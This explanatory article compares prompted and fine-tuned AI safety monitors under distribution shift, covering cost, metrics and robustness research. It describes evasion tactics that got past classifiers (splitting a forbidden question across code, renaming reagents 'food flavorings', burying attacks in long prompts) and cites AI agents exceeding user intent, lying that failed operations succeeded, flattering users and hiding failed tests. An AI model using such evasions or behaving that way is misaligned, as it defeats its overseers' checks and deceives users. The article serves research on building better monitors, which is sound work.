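# Prompted and fine-tuned safety classifiers under distribution shift

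## What are prompted and fine-tuned safety classifiers, and what is a distribution shift?

A safety classifier, or monitor, is a program that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs and scores them for harm or deception. Companies put monitors on chatbots, where a high score can stop a reply halfway through, and on coding agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer with little supervision. Most monitors are language models of two main kinds. A prompted classifier is a general language model that receives written instructions on what to flag and has not been trained on the classification task. A fine-tuned classifier is a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) developers have adjusted using labelled examples of that task.

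Developers build both prompted and fine-tuned classifiers using one set of data, then run them on another. The difference between the two sets is a distribution shift. Data from the same source as the training or tuning data is in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). The worry is that a monitor will do well on ID tests but miss much of the harm in real traffic, and that its operator won't be able to tell from the test results.

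### One conversation, two monitors

In an invented conversation, a user writes that she is taking a security course, that the only router within reach is her landlord's, and that she wants a script to try common passwords on its login page. The assistant replies with half a script and some advice about lockouts. Should a monitor flag this conversation?

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) includes a complete prompt for such cases. It opens with criteria that list what to block, such as cracking passwords and bypassing authentication, and what to allow, such as security courses and lab environments. It then gives indicators for each decision. A specific target and no stated authorisation count towards blocking, while incomplete code with a learning purpose counts towards allowing. The landlord's router case fits both the block and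 allow lists. The transcript comes next, followed by an instruction to answer only "1" for block or "0" for allow.

At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so an operator can calculate a score instead of relying only on the model's verdict. Martin and Roger use the score P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)). If the model puts 0.54 on "1", 0.36 on "0" and the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.6. Whether 0.6 leads to a block depends on the threshold, the score above which the monitor flags. Some operators don't use a score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) take the prompted model's reply as the decision, so they have no threshold to adjust.

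The model can also reason before it answers. It might write, for instance, that enrolling on a course doesn't give anyone permission to attack a landlord's router. This reasoning largely determines the final token, so the token's probability no longer reflects the model's confidence. Martin and Roger therefore ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 instead. Reasoning takes more computation, but in their tests the model classified better with it.

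A fine-tuned classifier is trained on labelled examples. For their cyber-harm data, Martin and Roger had a language model invent 10 user personas and 200 scenarios, half to block and half to allow, and then write up to 15 dialogues for each combination. They instructed the model to avoid grey areas in the scenarios. A stronger model graded the dialogues, and 46,623 remained after filtering. The training data therefore leaves out cases like the landlord's router by design, and a classifier trained on it can only score that conversation by extrapolating from clearer ones.

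Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct label a higher probability. With a label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and a predicted probability of harm *p*, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ]

A harmful example that gets *p* = 0.6 adds 0.51 to the loss, and one that gets 0.95 adds 0.05. The probability *p* can come from a classifier head, a small new layer that turns the model's internal state into a number between 0 and 1. It can also come from a single answer token, in which case the developer keeps the prompt format described above and computes the loss only on the "1" or "0". Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compared the two at Anthropic and found the answer token more accurate. They suggest this is because it stays closer to the model's original training and adds no new parameters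 that might overfit. They still chose a head for monitoring outputs, because it can produce a score at every token, so the system can stop a harmful reply before it is complete.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Martin and Roger use, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, so that a weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices with far fewer entries. With either method, the model then processes the landlord conversation once and outputs a probability, such as 0.93. The prompt may still include the written criteria, but the weights now encode a rule learned from the labels, and the two may differ.

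### Forms in between

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional trained classifier is never given the safety policy and learns it only indirectly, from what the unsafe examples have in common. In several designs, the difference between trained and prompted classifiers is smaller.

Few-shot prompting adds labelled examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Sharma and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples that their prompted classifier had got wrong. Adding more examples generally improved the classifier but made the prompt longer, and the classifier still did not perform as well as a fine-tuned one built on a smaller model.

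A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe, sometimes against a written policy that comes with each input. Meta trained Llama Guard, an early example, on several harm criteria and showed that it could also apply criteria absent from the training, as Martin and Roger recount. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing and gives a conclusion, so a gaming forum can supply a rule about cheating and a review site a rule about fake reviews. OpenAI trained the model's internal forerunner, Safety Reasoner, to apply policies by giving it policy-labelling tasks and rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts.

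OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) shows how much such training adds to prompting alone by comparing the larger model with its base model. On an internal test that counts an item as correct only if the label is right under every policy supplied, the trained model scored 46.3% and the base model 32.5%. On two older public datasets, the gain was only about 2.5 points of F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The internal test uses OpenAI's own policies and labels, which are presumably closest to the model's training data, so the smaller gain may better indicate what an outside user can expect. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

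A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes the score σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the vector of activations, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A probe needs labelled data just as a fine-tuned classifier does, but training it leaves the language model unchanged. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic also tested an approach between the two. They retrained a copy of the guarded model's final layer and shared all the earlier layers with the guarded model. This performed about as well as a separate classifier that costs a quarter as much to run as the guarded model.

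### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that a monitor scores 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations. These invented counts show what happens at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 95 | 5 | 500 | 9,500 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. In the table, it is 80% at the higher threshold and 95% at the lower. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 1% and 5%. Since flagging more cases can raise recall, researchers often report recall at a fixed false positive rate. They choose the threshold at which the monitor flags, say, 1% of harmless conversations, and then measure the share of harmful ones it flags. The monitor in the table has a recall of 80% at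 a 1% false positive rate.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure how well a particular threshold works. If every score rises by the same amount on new data, AUROC stays the same, but a threshold set earlier can flag far too many harmless examples.

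AUROC also gives most of its weight to false positive rates that no operator would accept, such as 30% or 60%. Cunningham et al. and Martin and Roger therefore use logAUC, which measures the area under the curve only between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. logAUC is also less noisy than recall at any single false positive rate.

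### Who uses which, and at what cost

Running a second language model on everything the first one processes is expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor about as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of serving that model. A monitor's cost depends mainly on the cost of processing input, because conversations are mostly input. In a sample of traffic to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens.

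This is one reason why Anthropic fine-tuned its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers to guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using conversations that a model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Fine-tuning let them use a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. The prompted alternatives ran on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of them cost more and stopped fewer jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Because the classifiers differed in both model size and training, the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues had begun with prompted classifiers, and switched partly because training data let them fix weaknesses systematically as testers found them.

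A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system in which a probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision on those exchanges uses a weighted average of the two scores. In a month's trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the computation that a single fine-tuned classifier reading every exchange had needed. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1%. The probe saves computation because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. By the paper's estimate, a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

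Google pairs its probes with a prompted model. Kramár and colleagues report that probes for cyber misuse now run in public versions of Gemini. In their experiments, a probe classified the clear cases, and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The pair had slightly lower weighted error than Flash alone at around a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI similarly uses small trained classifiers to pick out relevant content and Safety Reasoner to judge it against a detailed policy. OpenAI says safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

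Monitors of coding agents are more often plain prompted models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that decides, in place of the user, whether Claude Code, the company's coding agent, may run a command. Its prompt contains more than twenty rules on what to block, a list of exceptions, and a slot in which customers name the systems they trust. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might use them to talk it into approving a command. It first gives a one-token yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the second step cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also lowered recall, and the full pipeline missed 17%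 of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

Those 52 cases also suggest why Anthropic did not train a classifier. Labeled examples of such actions are rare, and what counts as forbidden varies between customers' systems. A written rule needs no examples, and customers can edit it. The results were good enough for Anthropic to make the monitor standard on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one plainly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor caught 89%. People who click through dozens of prompts in a session are a weak baseline, and the notice still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

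### Kinds of distribution shift

"Out-of-distribution" covers several different changes, and a monitor may cope with one and fail on another.

- New topic or style. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. Length can matter as much as subject. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and then hid attacks in prompts of up to a million tokens. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones, because the harmless text swamped the signal.
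- New kind of harm. A monitor trained on dangerous requests meets an assistant that tells the user a failed operation has succeeded. This is one of the test cases of Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They separate unfamiliar prompts from unfamiliar responses to ordinary prompts, such as extreme flattery in answer to an everyday question.
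- Changed policy. A forum that used to tolerate talk of cheating in games decides to ban it. The posts are the same as before, but the correct labels are different. A prompted classifier needs a new paragraph, and a fine-tuned one needs new labels and another round of training.
- Changed share of harmful cases. At the higher threshold in the table above, 80 of the 180 flagged conversations are harmful. If harmful conversations become ten times rarer, the monitor flags 8 of them along with the same 100 harmless ones. Recall and the false positive rate have not moved, yet a reviewer now finds real harm in 7% of flags where it used to be 44%.
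- New language. Feng and colleagues translate safe English conversations into Swahili. A good monitor should let them pass, and one that treats everything unfamiliar as suspect will not.
- Deliberate evasion. Testers of Anthropic's earlier classifiers scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and had the model put it back together. Others, according to Cunningham and colleagues in the *Constitutional Classifiers++* paper, got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Here the shift is a response to the monitor, since attackers keep trying until they find a change that works.

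### What counts as familiar data

Whoever trained a fine-tuned classifier can fairly easily tell whether a test conversation is familiar or new to it, by checking whether the conversation comes from the same source as the labelled training examples. Feng and colleagues ran this kind of check on the 85,164 conversations used to train their guard models. They used a language model to search samples of the training set for the failures they meant to hold out, such as lies about failed operations. For most types of failure, it flagged matches in fewer than 1% of cases, and most of those were false positives.

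A prompted classifier has no such file. The nearest equivalent is the set of examples somebody used to choose the prompt's wording and set the threshold, which may be small or unrecorded. The underlying model was also trained on pretraining data, usually a large part of the public internet, which companies seldom disclose, and then on further data that usually includes a lot of safety material. Its training data may well include a public moderation dataset from 2022, perhaps with the labels. If a prompted classifier does equally well on two datasets, it may be robust to the difference between them, or its model may have been trained on both. The same problem affects effective robustness, which compares a model's OOD accuracy with the accuracy predicted from its ID accuracy, because someone has to decide which data is ID.

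Feng and colleagues see the same problem with off-the-shelf guard models, whose safety training is also vast. They point out that if someone did collect failures that were new to these models, the next generation would probably be trained on them. They therefore train their own monitors, starting from a pretrained model and using a deliberately narrow dataset. Some of the failures in their tests must still occur in the pretraining data. They argue that this matters little, because models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly in later training, which they control in their experiments. The argument does not help with a commercial model used as a prompted classifier, because outsiders know as little about its later training as about its pretraining.

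## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

For many image classifiers, accuracy on familiar data does predict accuracy on new data. In 2020 and 2021, researchers tested thousands of models on pairs of datasets and found that a model's ID accuracy almost determined its OOD accuracy, a pattern they named "accuracy on the line". If it held for monitors, an operator could pick the monitor with the best ID score and expect it to do best on real traffic too. Later experiments, several from 2025 and 2026, show that the pattern depends on which models and new data are tested, and that it can reverse.

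### Accuracy on the line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, under 213 test conditions. One new test set, ImageNetV2, recreated ImageNet's own test set with newly collected photographs. The 78 models without special robustness training all scored lower on ImageNetV2 but stayed in nearly the same order. A line fitted to their scores had an r² of 1.00 after rounding, which means that accuracy on the original test set accounted for practically all the variation in accuracy on the new one. The fit was almost as good for a set of objects photographed in varied scenes and for frames from a set of videos (0.95 each). It was looser for a second set of videos (0.83), perhaps because the categories there match ImageNet's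 poorly.

The line is straight only on transformed axes. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a one-point gain means more near the top than in the middle. The logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), corrects for this. Going from 50% to 51% raises the logit by 0.04, while going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, raises it by 0.70. The probit stretches the scale similarly, using the normal distribution, and works about equally well.

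A year later, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the fit was 0.99 or better on four other image collections. For satellite photographs taken several years after the training images, it was 0.98. The old methods fell on the same line as the neural networks. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

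Theory had not led anyone to expect this. The classical result says only that the two accuracies differ by at most some distance *d* between the two distributions:

|acc(ID) − acc(OOD)| ≤ *d*

With *d* = 0.2, the bound allows models that score 90% on familiar data to score anywhere from 70% to 100% on new data. In the experiments, however, the models' scores on new data fell along a line when plotted against their scores on familiar data. Miller and colleagues offer a simple Gaussian model as a first explanation. In this model, how closely the scores fit a line depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance, or how the features vary together.

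The same papers also report cases where ID accuracy did not predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to spot tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is random guessing, to 95% on these slides. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. One possible reason is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a model can do well on the ID test by recognising near-copies of its training examples. Synthetic training data for monitors carries a similar risk. Martin and Roger's cyber dialogues come from 200 scenarios, each written up many times. If a developer splits such data at random, the test set will contain scenarios that also appear in the training set.

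Taori and colleagues found a different kind of failure on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a particular ResNet-50 model had misclassified them. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on the set, while more accurate ones improved steeply, so the line bent sharply. Testers often build test sets for monitors in the same way, by collecting attacks that got past the current system. Results on such a set partly reflect which monitor the testers were attacking.

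### Effective robustness

Researchers can use the line to test whether a model is more accurate on new data than its ID accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues call this extra accuracy "effective robustness". Calculating it takes three steps.

1. Test many ordinary models on both datasets and fit the baseline trend, logit(OOD) = *a* + *b* · logit(ID).
2. Put the new model's ID accuracy into the equation and convert the result back into an accuracy. This is the prediction.
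3. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual OOD accuracy.

Suppose that one baseline model scores 80% on familiar data and 60% on new data, and another scores 90% and 75%. The logits of the ID accuracies are 1.386 and 2.197, and those of the OOD accuracies are 0.405 and 1.099. The slope is therefore

*b* = (1.099 − 0.405) / (2.197 − 1.386) ≈ 0.855

and the intercept is *a* = 0.405 − 0.855 × 1.386 ≈ −0.78. A new model scores 85% on familiar data, which is a logit of 1.735. The predicted OOD logit is −0.78 + 0.855 × 1.735 ≈ 0.70, or 66.9%. If the model actually scores 72%, its effective robustness is about +5 points. A real baseline needs far more than two models, since two points always lie on a line.

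The table adds a fourth model, an ordinary one with 95% ID accuracy that falls exactly on the trend.

| Model | ID | OOD | Raw drop | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 | 60% | 0 |
| Baseline 2 | 90% | 75% | 15 | 75% | 0 |
| New model | 85% | 72% | 13 | 66.9% | +5.1 |
| Strong ordinary model | 95% | 85% | 10 | 85% | 0 |

The raw drop in accuracy is a misleading measure of robustness. Baseline 2 loses less than baseline 1 because it is a better classifier, not because it is more robust than the trend predicts. The strong ordinary model has the smallest drop of all but no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues give an example in which the more accurate model has the larger drop. It falls from 90% to 76%, while the other falls from 80% to 75%, so it is still slightly better on the new data.

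Effective robustness corrects for this and is useful for studying training methods, but it is a poor guide to which monitor to buy, because an operator needs high accuracy on new data, however it comes about. In the table, the strong ordinary model has an effective robustness of zero but beats the new model by 13 points on new data. A method can even raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on new data. Taori and colleagues took models trained on images that had been altered to fool them, and tested them on the hardest frame from each short stretch of video. The models beat their predicted accuracy by 6.7 points on average, but the ResNet-50 models among them scored 8.5 points lower on the same frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Their ID accuracy had fallen so far that even a poor result beat the prediction. Taori and colleagues therefore call for also measuring relative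 robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes.

By both measures, most methods meant to make image classifiers robust did little on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of them, and the best of the highly accurate models gained only about 1 to 2 points of effective robustness. One model trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

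Accuracy is a doubtful measure for a monitor. In the previous section's invented traffic, with 100 harmful conversations and 10,000 harmless ones, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The formula works for any score between 0 and 1, so one could instead fit a line through recall at a fixed false positive rate. But the tight linear fits from 2020 and 2021 used accuracy on test sets without that kind of imbalance, so they don't establish that recall at a strict threshold would fit a line as closely.

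### Models with different training data

Measuring effective robustness requires an ID test set, but a test set that is familiar to one model may be new to another. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of ID test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the new data. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models' line and looked more robust. With held-out YFCC photographs as the ID test set, the ImageNet models looked more robust, even though the models and their accuracy on ImageNetV2 had not changed.

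A model does better on new data than predicted when its "in-distribution" (ID) test doesn't match its training data. Such a test is already a test on new data, so the model scores lower on it, and the lower score makes the prediction too low.

Their correction uses one ID test set for each source of training data. With accuracies *x* and *y* on two such sets, the prediction becomes

logit(OOD) = *w*₁ · logit(*x*) + *w*₂ · logit(*y*) + *c*

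which is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is again the actual OOD accuracy minus the prediction. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained models on each source, on parts of each source, and on mixtures of the two. In one experiment, with 148 models and CIFAR-10.2 as the new data, ImageNet models seemed to have 3.9 points of effective robustness when CIFAR-10 was the only ID test set. With both ID test sets this shrank to 0.6 points, within the spread between models. The apparent advantage came almost entirely from the choice of ID test. Shi and colleagues think the same error may explain much of the robustness that earlier papers had credited to CLIP, a family of models that learn from captioned images and can classify photographs without training on the task.

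This mistake is easy to make when comparing prompted and fine-tuned monitors. Suppose two monitors both score 75% on new traffic. On held-out data from the fine-tuned monitor's training source, the fine-tuned monitor scores 90% and the prompted one scores 80%. On the trend line from the worked example, the fine-tuned monitor matches its predicted score, while the prompted one beats its prediction of 60% by 15 points. A report could call the prompted monitor much more robust, although both score the same on new traffic. Now suppose that somebody wrote the prompt while looking at a second set of examples, on which the prompted monitor scores 90% and the fine-tuned one 80%. If that set is the ID test and the trend is the same, the fine-tuned monitor beats its prediction by 15 points instead.

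So a claim that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning needs results from at least two ID test sets. The full correction is hard to carry out because it requires a test set that resembles the prompted model's own training data, which only the developer could build for most commercial models. It also requires dozens of baseline models, and an operator may have only three candidates. Such an operator is safer reporting each monitor's results on several new datasets side by side and leaving out effective robustness.

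### How wrong labels can reverse the relation

When the combination of data and training is bad enough, the models that do best on familiar data do worst on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives sufficient conditions for this in a linear classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the label by the sign of the sum.

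In this setting, a few signal features are enough to classify every example correctly. The many other features are nuisance features, unrelated to the label. The distribution shift changes only the nuisance features, so a classifier that ignored them would be just as accurate after the shift.

1. Some training labels are wrong, and training continues until the classifier fits all of them. The signal features can't account for a wrong label, because they point to the right one. The classifier has to memorise the example through its nuisance features, and these acquire weights. The theorem requires each of these weights to have a size between a minimum τ and a maximum *M*.
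2. On new data, the nuisance features move, on average, in a direction that lowers the classifier's score. The quantity γ measures how far they move against the weights.
3. The classifier's correct decisions are not very confident. For an example with a positive score, the score is smaller than the total pull of the shift, which is at least *n*τγ when *n* nuisance features have weights.

If all three conditions hold, the probability that the shift flips a positive decision is at least

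1 − exp( −*n* (τγ − *C*/*n*)² / (2σ²*M*²) )

where *C* is the highest score that any example gets and σ limits how much the shift varies from case to case. Suppose that every nuisance weight is 0.1, the average shift against the weights is 0.5, σ is 1 and the highest score is 2. With 50 nuisance features in use, the formula guarantees only that the shift flips 22% of positive decisions. With 100, it guarantees 99%. If a positive score means "harmful", each flip is a harmful case that the monitor misses.

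A model uses more nuisance features when it has more wrong labels to memorise, and a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels. In a simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, Sanyal and colleagues found that more training data raised ID accuracy whether or not some labels were wrong. It also raised OOD accuracy when all the labels were right, but lowered it when some were wrong. Across models trained on different amounts of noisy data, higher ID accuracy therefore went with lower OOD accuracy.

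The same reversal appeared in neural networks. One experiment used satellite photographs in which the region of the world partly gave away the label, with a label-noise rate of 0.5. Among more than 400 trained models, those that had fitted every noisy label tended to have lower OOD accuracy when their ID accuracy was higher. Models trained on clean labels showed a positive relation, even though the geographic shortcut was still there. Wrong labels without a shortcut did not cause the reversal in these datasets either. The relation was positive but weaker for models that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because the researchers had stopped training early.

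The conditions for this reversal are fairly common in monitor training data. People disagree about what is harmful, so some labels will be wrong whichever standard is used, and datasets contain many surface features that correlate with the label by accident. However, a noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, the theorem covers linear classifiers, and the reversal appeared only when the model had memorised the wrong labels. Fine-tuning with few passes over the data, or with LoRA's small corrections, gives the model less opportunity to do this. Training accuracy close to 100% on labels known to contain mistakes is a warning sign that developers can check for.

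### Averages that hide a reversal

Even when ID and OOD accuracy are linearly related across a whole dataset, they may not be in large parts of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines several standard benchmarks, including Civil Comments, in which classifiers label online comments as toxic or not. Its new data consists of 52,823 comments with a different mix of references to gender, religion and race. Across 710 text models, from BERT to GPT-2, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.98, about as strong as any in the image experiments.

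Salaudeen and colleagues then used an algorithm to search for the comments that would make this correlation as low as possible. It found 25,000, almost half of the set, on which the correlation was −0.96. On those comments, the models that did better on familiar data did worse. For 25,000 comments picked at random, the correlation was again 0.98. It was also 0.98 for the 25,000 most misclassified comments, so the search had not simply found the hardest ones.

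A search for a bad subset will tend to find one, so the paper measures the correlation on models not used in the search. A correlation describes how regular the relation is but gives little information about its size, so better models might lose ten points on those comments or only one. A measure based on ranks alone gave a weaker correlation of −0.73. The subset made up more than 70% of one benchmark, a collection of chest X-rays, but about 6% of another, a collection of drawings and photographs.

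Average accuracy can look fine while the errors fall on particular groups. Salaudeen and colleagues give this reply to the objection that relying on a feature is no mistake if it helps across all traffic, which is what an operator cares about. A stronger reply for monitors is that attackers adapt to the monitor, so their conversations end up in whichever part of the data it handles badly.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which a shift tests whether a model relies on shortcuts. It argues that ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive relation under those conditions, yet they do in most popular benchmarks. On this view, a strong positive relation is a sign that the shortcuts in the old data still work in the new data, so relying on them would not make a monitor fail the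 test.

In their search for reversed subsets, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also ran vision-language models on the image benchmarks without training them on the task, much as a prompted classifier runs. On the subsets where trained classifiers had shown a reversal, the correlation for these models stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as robustness. The models had not been trained for the task on the "familiar" half of the benchmark, so both halves may have been new to them. Or, since the datasets are public, both may have been in their training data.

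### Choosing a model and predicting its score

An operator could use accuracy on the line to predict which of several monitors will do best on new data, or how well a given monitor will do there. The evidence is much stronger for the first use.

In *GLUE-X*, the broadest test on text, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models on eight standard tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. The models ranked in mostly the same order on the new data as on the familiar data. ELECTRA-large had the highest average of the 19 fine-tuned models on both the familiar data (89.2) and the new data (74.6), and the smallest GPT-2 had the lowest on both (79.3 and 61.2). But the models lost about a fifth of their performance on average when tested on the new data. Part of that loss reflects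 harder data, since human annotators' scores also fell, from 87.1 to 80.1.

The strength of the relation between ID and OOD scores depended mainly on the choice of OOD dataset. The relation was roughly linear for most tasks, but it was inverse for MRPC, a paraphrase task, so models that ranked higher on ID data tended to rank lower on OOD data. On the new paraphrase data, T5-small, with 61 million parameters, scored 71.6, while RoBERTa-large, with about six times as many, scored 65.2. Yang and colleagues suspect that small test samples contributed to the inverse relation. An operator who saw only the ID scores could not have known that MRPC was an exception.

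Even when the linear trend holds, it can only separate a good model from a mediocre one, not two models with similar ID accuracy. On the trend from the worked example, a monitor with 91% ID accuracy should score 76.8% on new data, against 75% for one with 90%. That 1.8-point difference is smaller than the errors of some excellent fits. One of the single-line fits reported by Shi and colleagues had an R² of 0.98, but its predictions were still wrong by 2.2 points on average.

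Predicting a score also requires the values of *a* and *b* for the particular shift. The direct way to get them is to label some of the new data and run many baseline models on it, but an operator who has those labels can test the monitor on them directly. A trend from another shift can't be used instead, because each shift has its own. Even for one shift, the trend may depend on the kind of model. On photographs from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

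*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows how much a standard test can overstate the accuracy of classifiers that detect malicious prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, accuracy was 8.4 points lower on datasets left out of training than on a standard test. The paper also tested seven standard techniques for making classifiers generalize to new data. The best improved results on left-out datasets by 0.7 points. The worst, which removes information about an example's source dataset from the model's internal representation, lowered them by 1.75 points. This suggests that the model represents a prompt's source and its maliciousness in overlapping ways, so a developer can't remove the source information without losing some of what the classifier needs to detect malicious prompts. The paper tuned these techniques only moderately, so better settings may exist.

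Some methods estimate OOD accuracy without labels, for instance from how often several models agree on the new examples. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared a range of these methods on image data. On one benchmark, the estimates ranked models fairly well when the test sets differed by category and contained no strong shortcuts, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The methods failed when a shortcut tied the categories to some other attribute, which is when an operator would most want a warning.

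A monitor could instead flag inputs that look unfamiliar and pass them to a person, but high in-distribution accuracy doesn't guarantee that it can recognise them either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one image classifier that differed in their training. Up to the accuracy of the standard version, more accurate classifiers were also better at recognising unfamiliar images. Above that accuracy, the relationship was very slightly negative.

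Labelled OOD data avoids all of these difficulties for the dataset it comes from, but it may not help with a different one. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used 128 training examples from either the SNLI dataset or a similar one, then tested the models on seven other datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI. Random guessing gives 50%.

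| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models' accuracy differs by two points on familiar data. OPT is 16 points better than the other model on SciTail, a set of science questions, and 20 points worse on PAWS, which pairs sentences that share most of their words. Someone who tested OPT only on MNLI would have seen 86% accuracy and might have concluded that it performs well on new data, but its accuracy on PAWS was at chance level.

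Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether doing better than expected on one new dataset is correlated with doing better than expected on another. Repeatedly during fine-tuning, they predicted each model's accuracy on each new dataset from its current ID accuracy, then subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy. This is effective robustness again, but with checkpoints of a single model in place of many baseline models. They then correlated these differences for every pair of datasets. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and neither larger models nor a different training set produced a consistent pattern.

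The experiment covers one task, few training examples and models that are small by current standards, and some of the test data may have been in the pretraining data. But the task is similar in form to a monitor's, since the model reads a text and answers with one of a few labels. For a monitor, the result means that a good score on one unfamiliar dataset, such as jailbreaks from a public forum, is weak evidence of how it will score on another, such as harmful requests in Swahili or transcripts of a coding agent hiding a failed test.

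## Do prompted language models keep more of their accuracy than fine-tuned ones?

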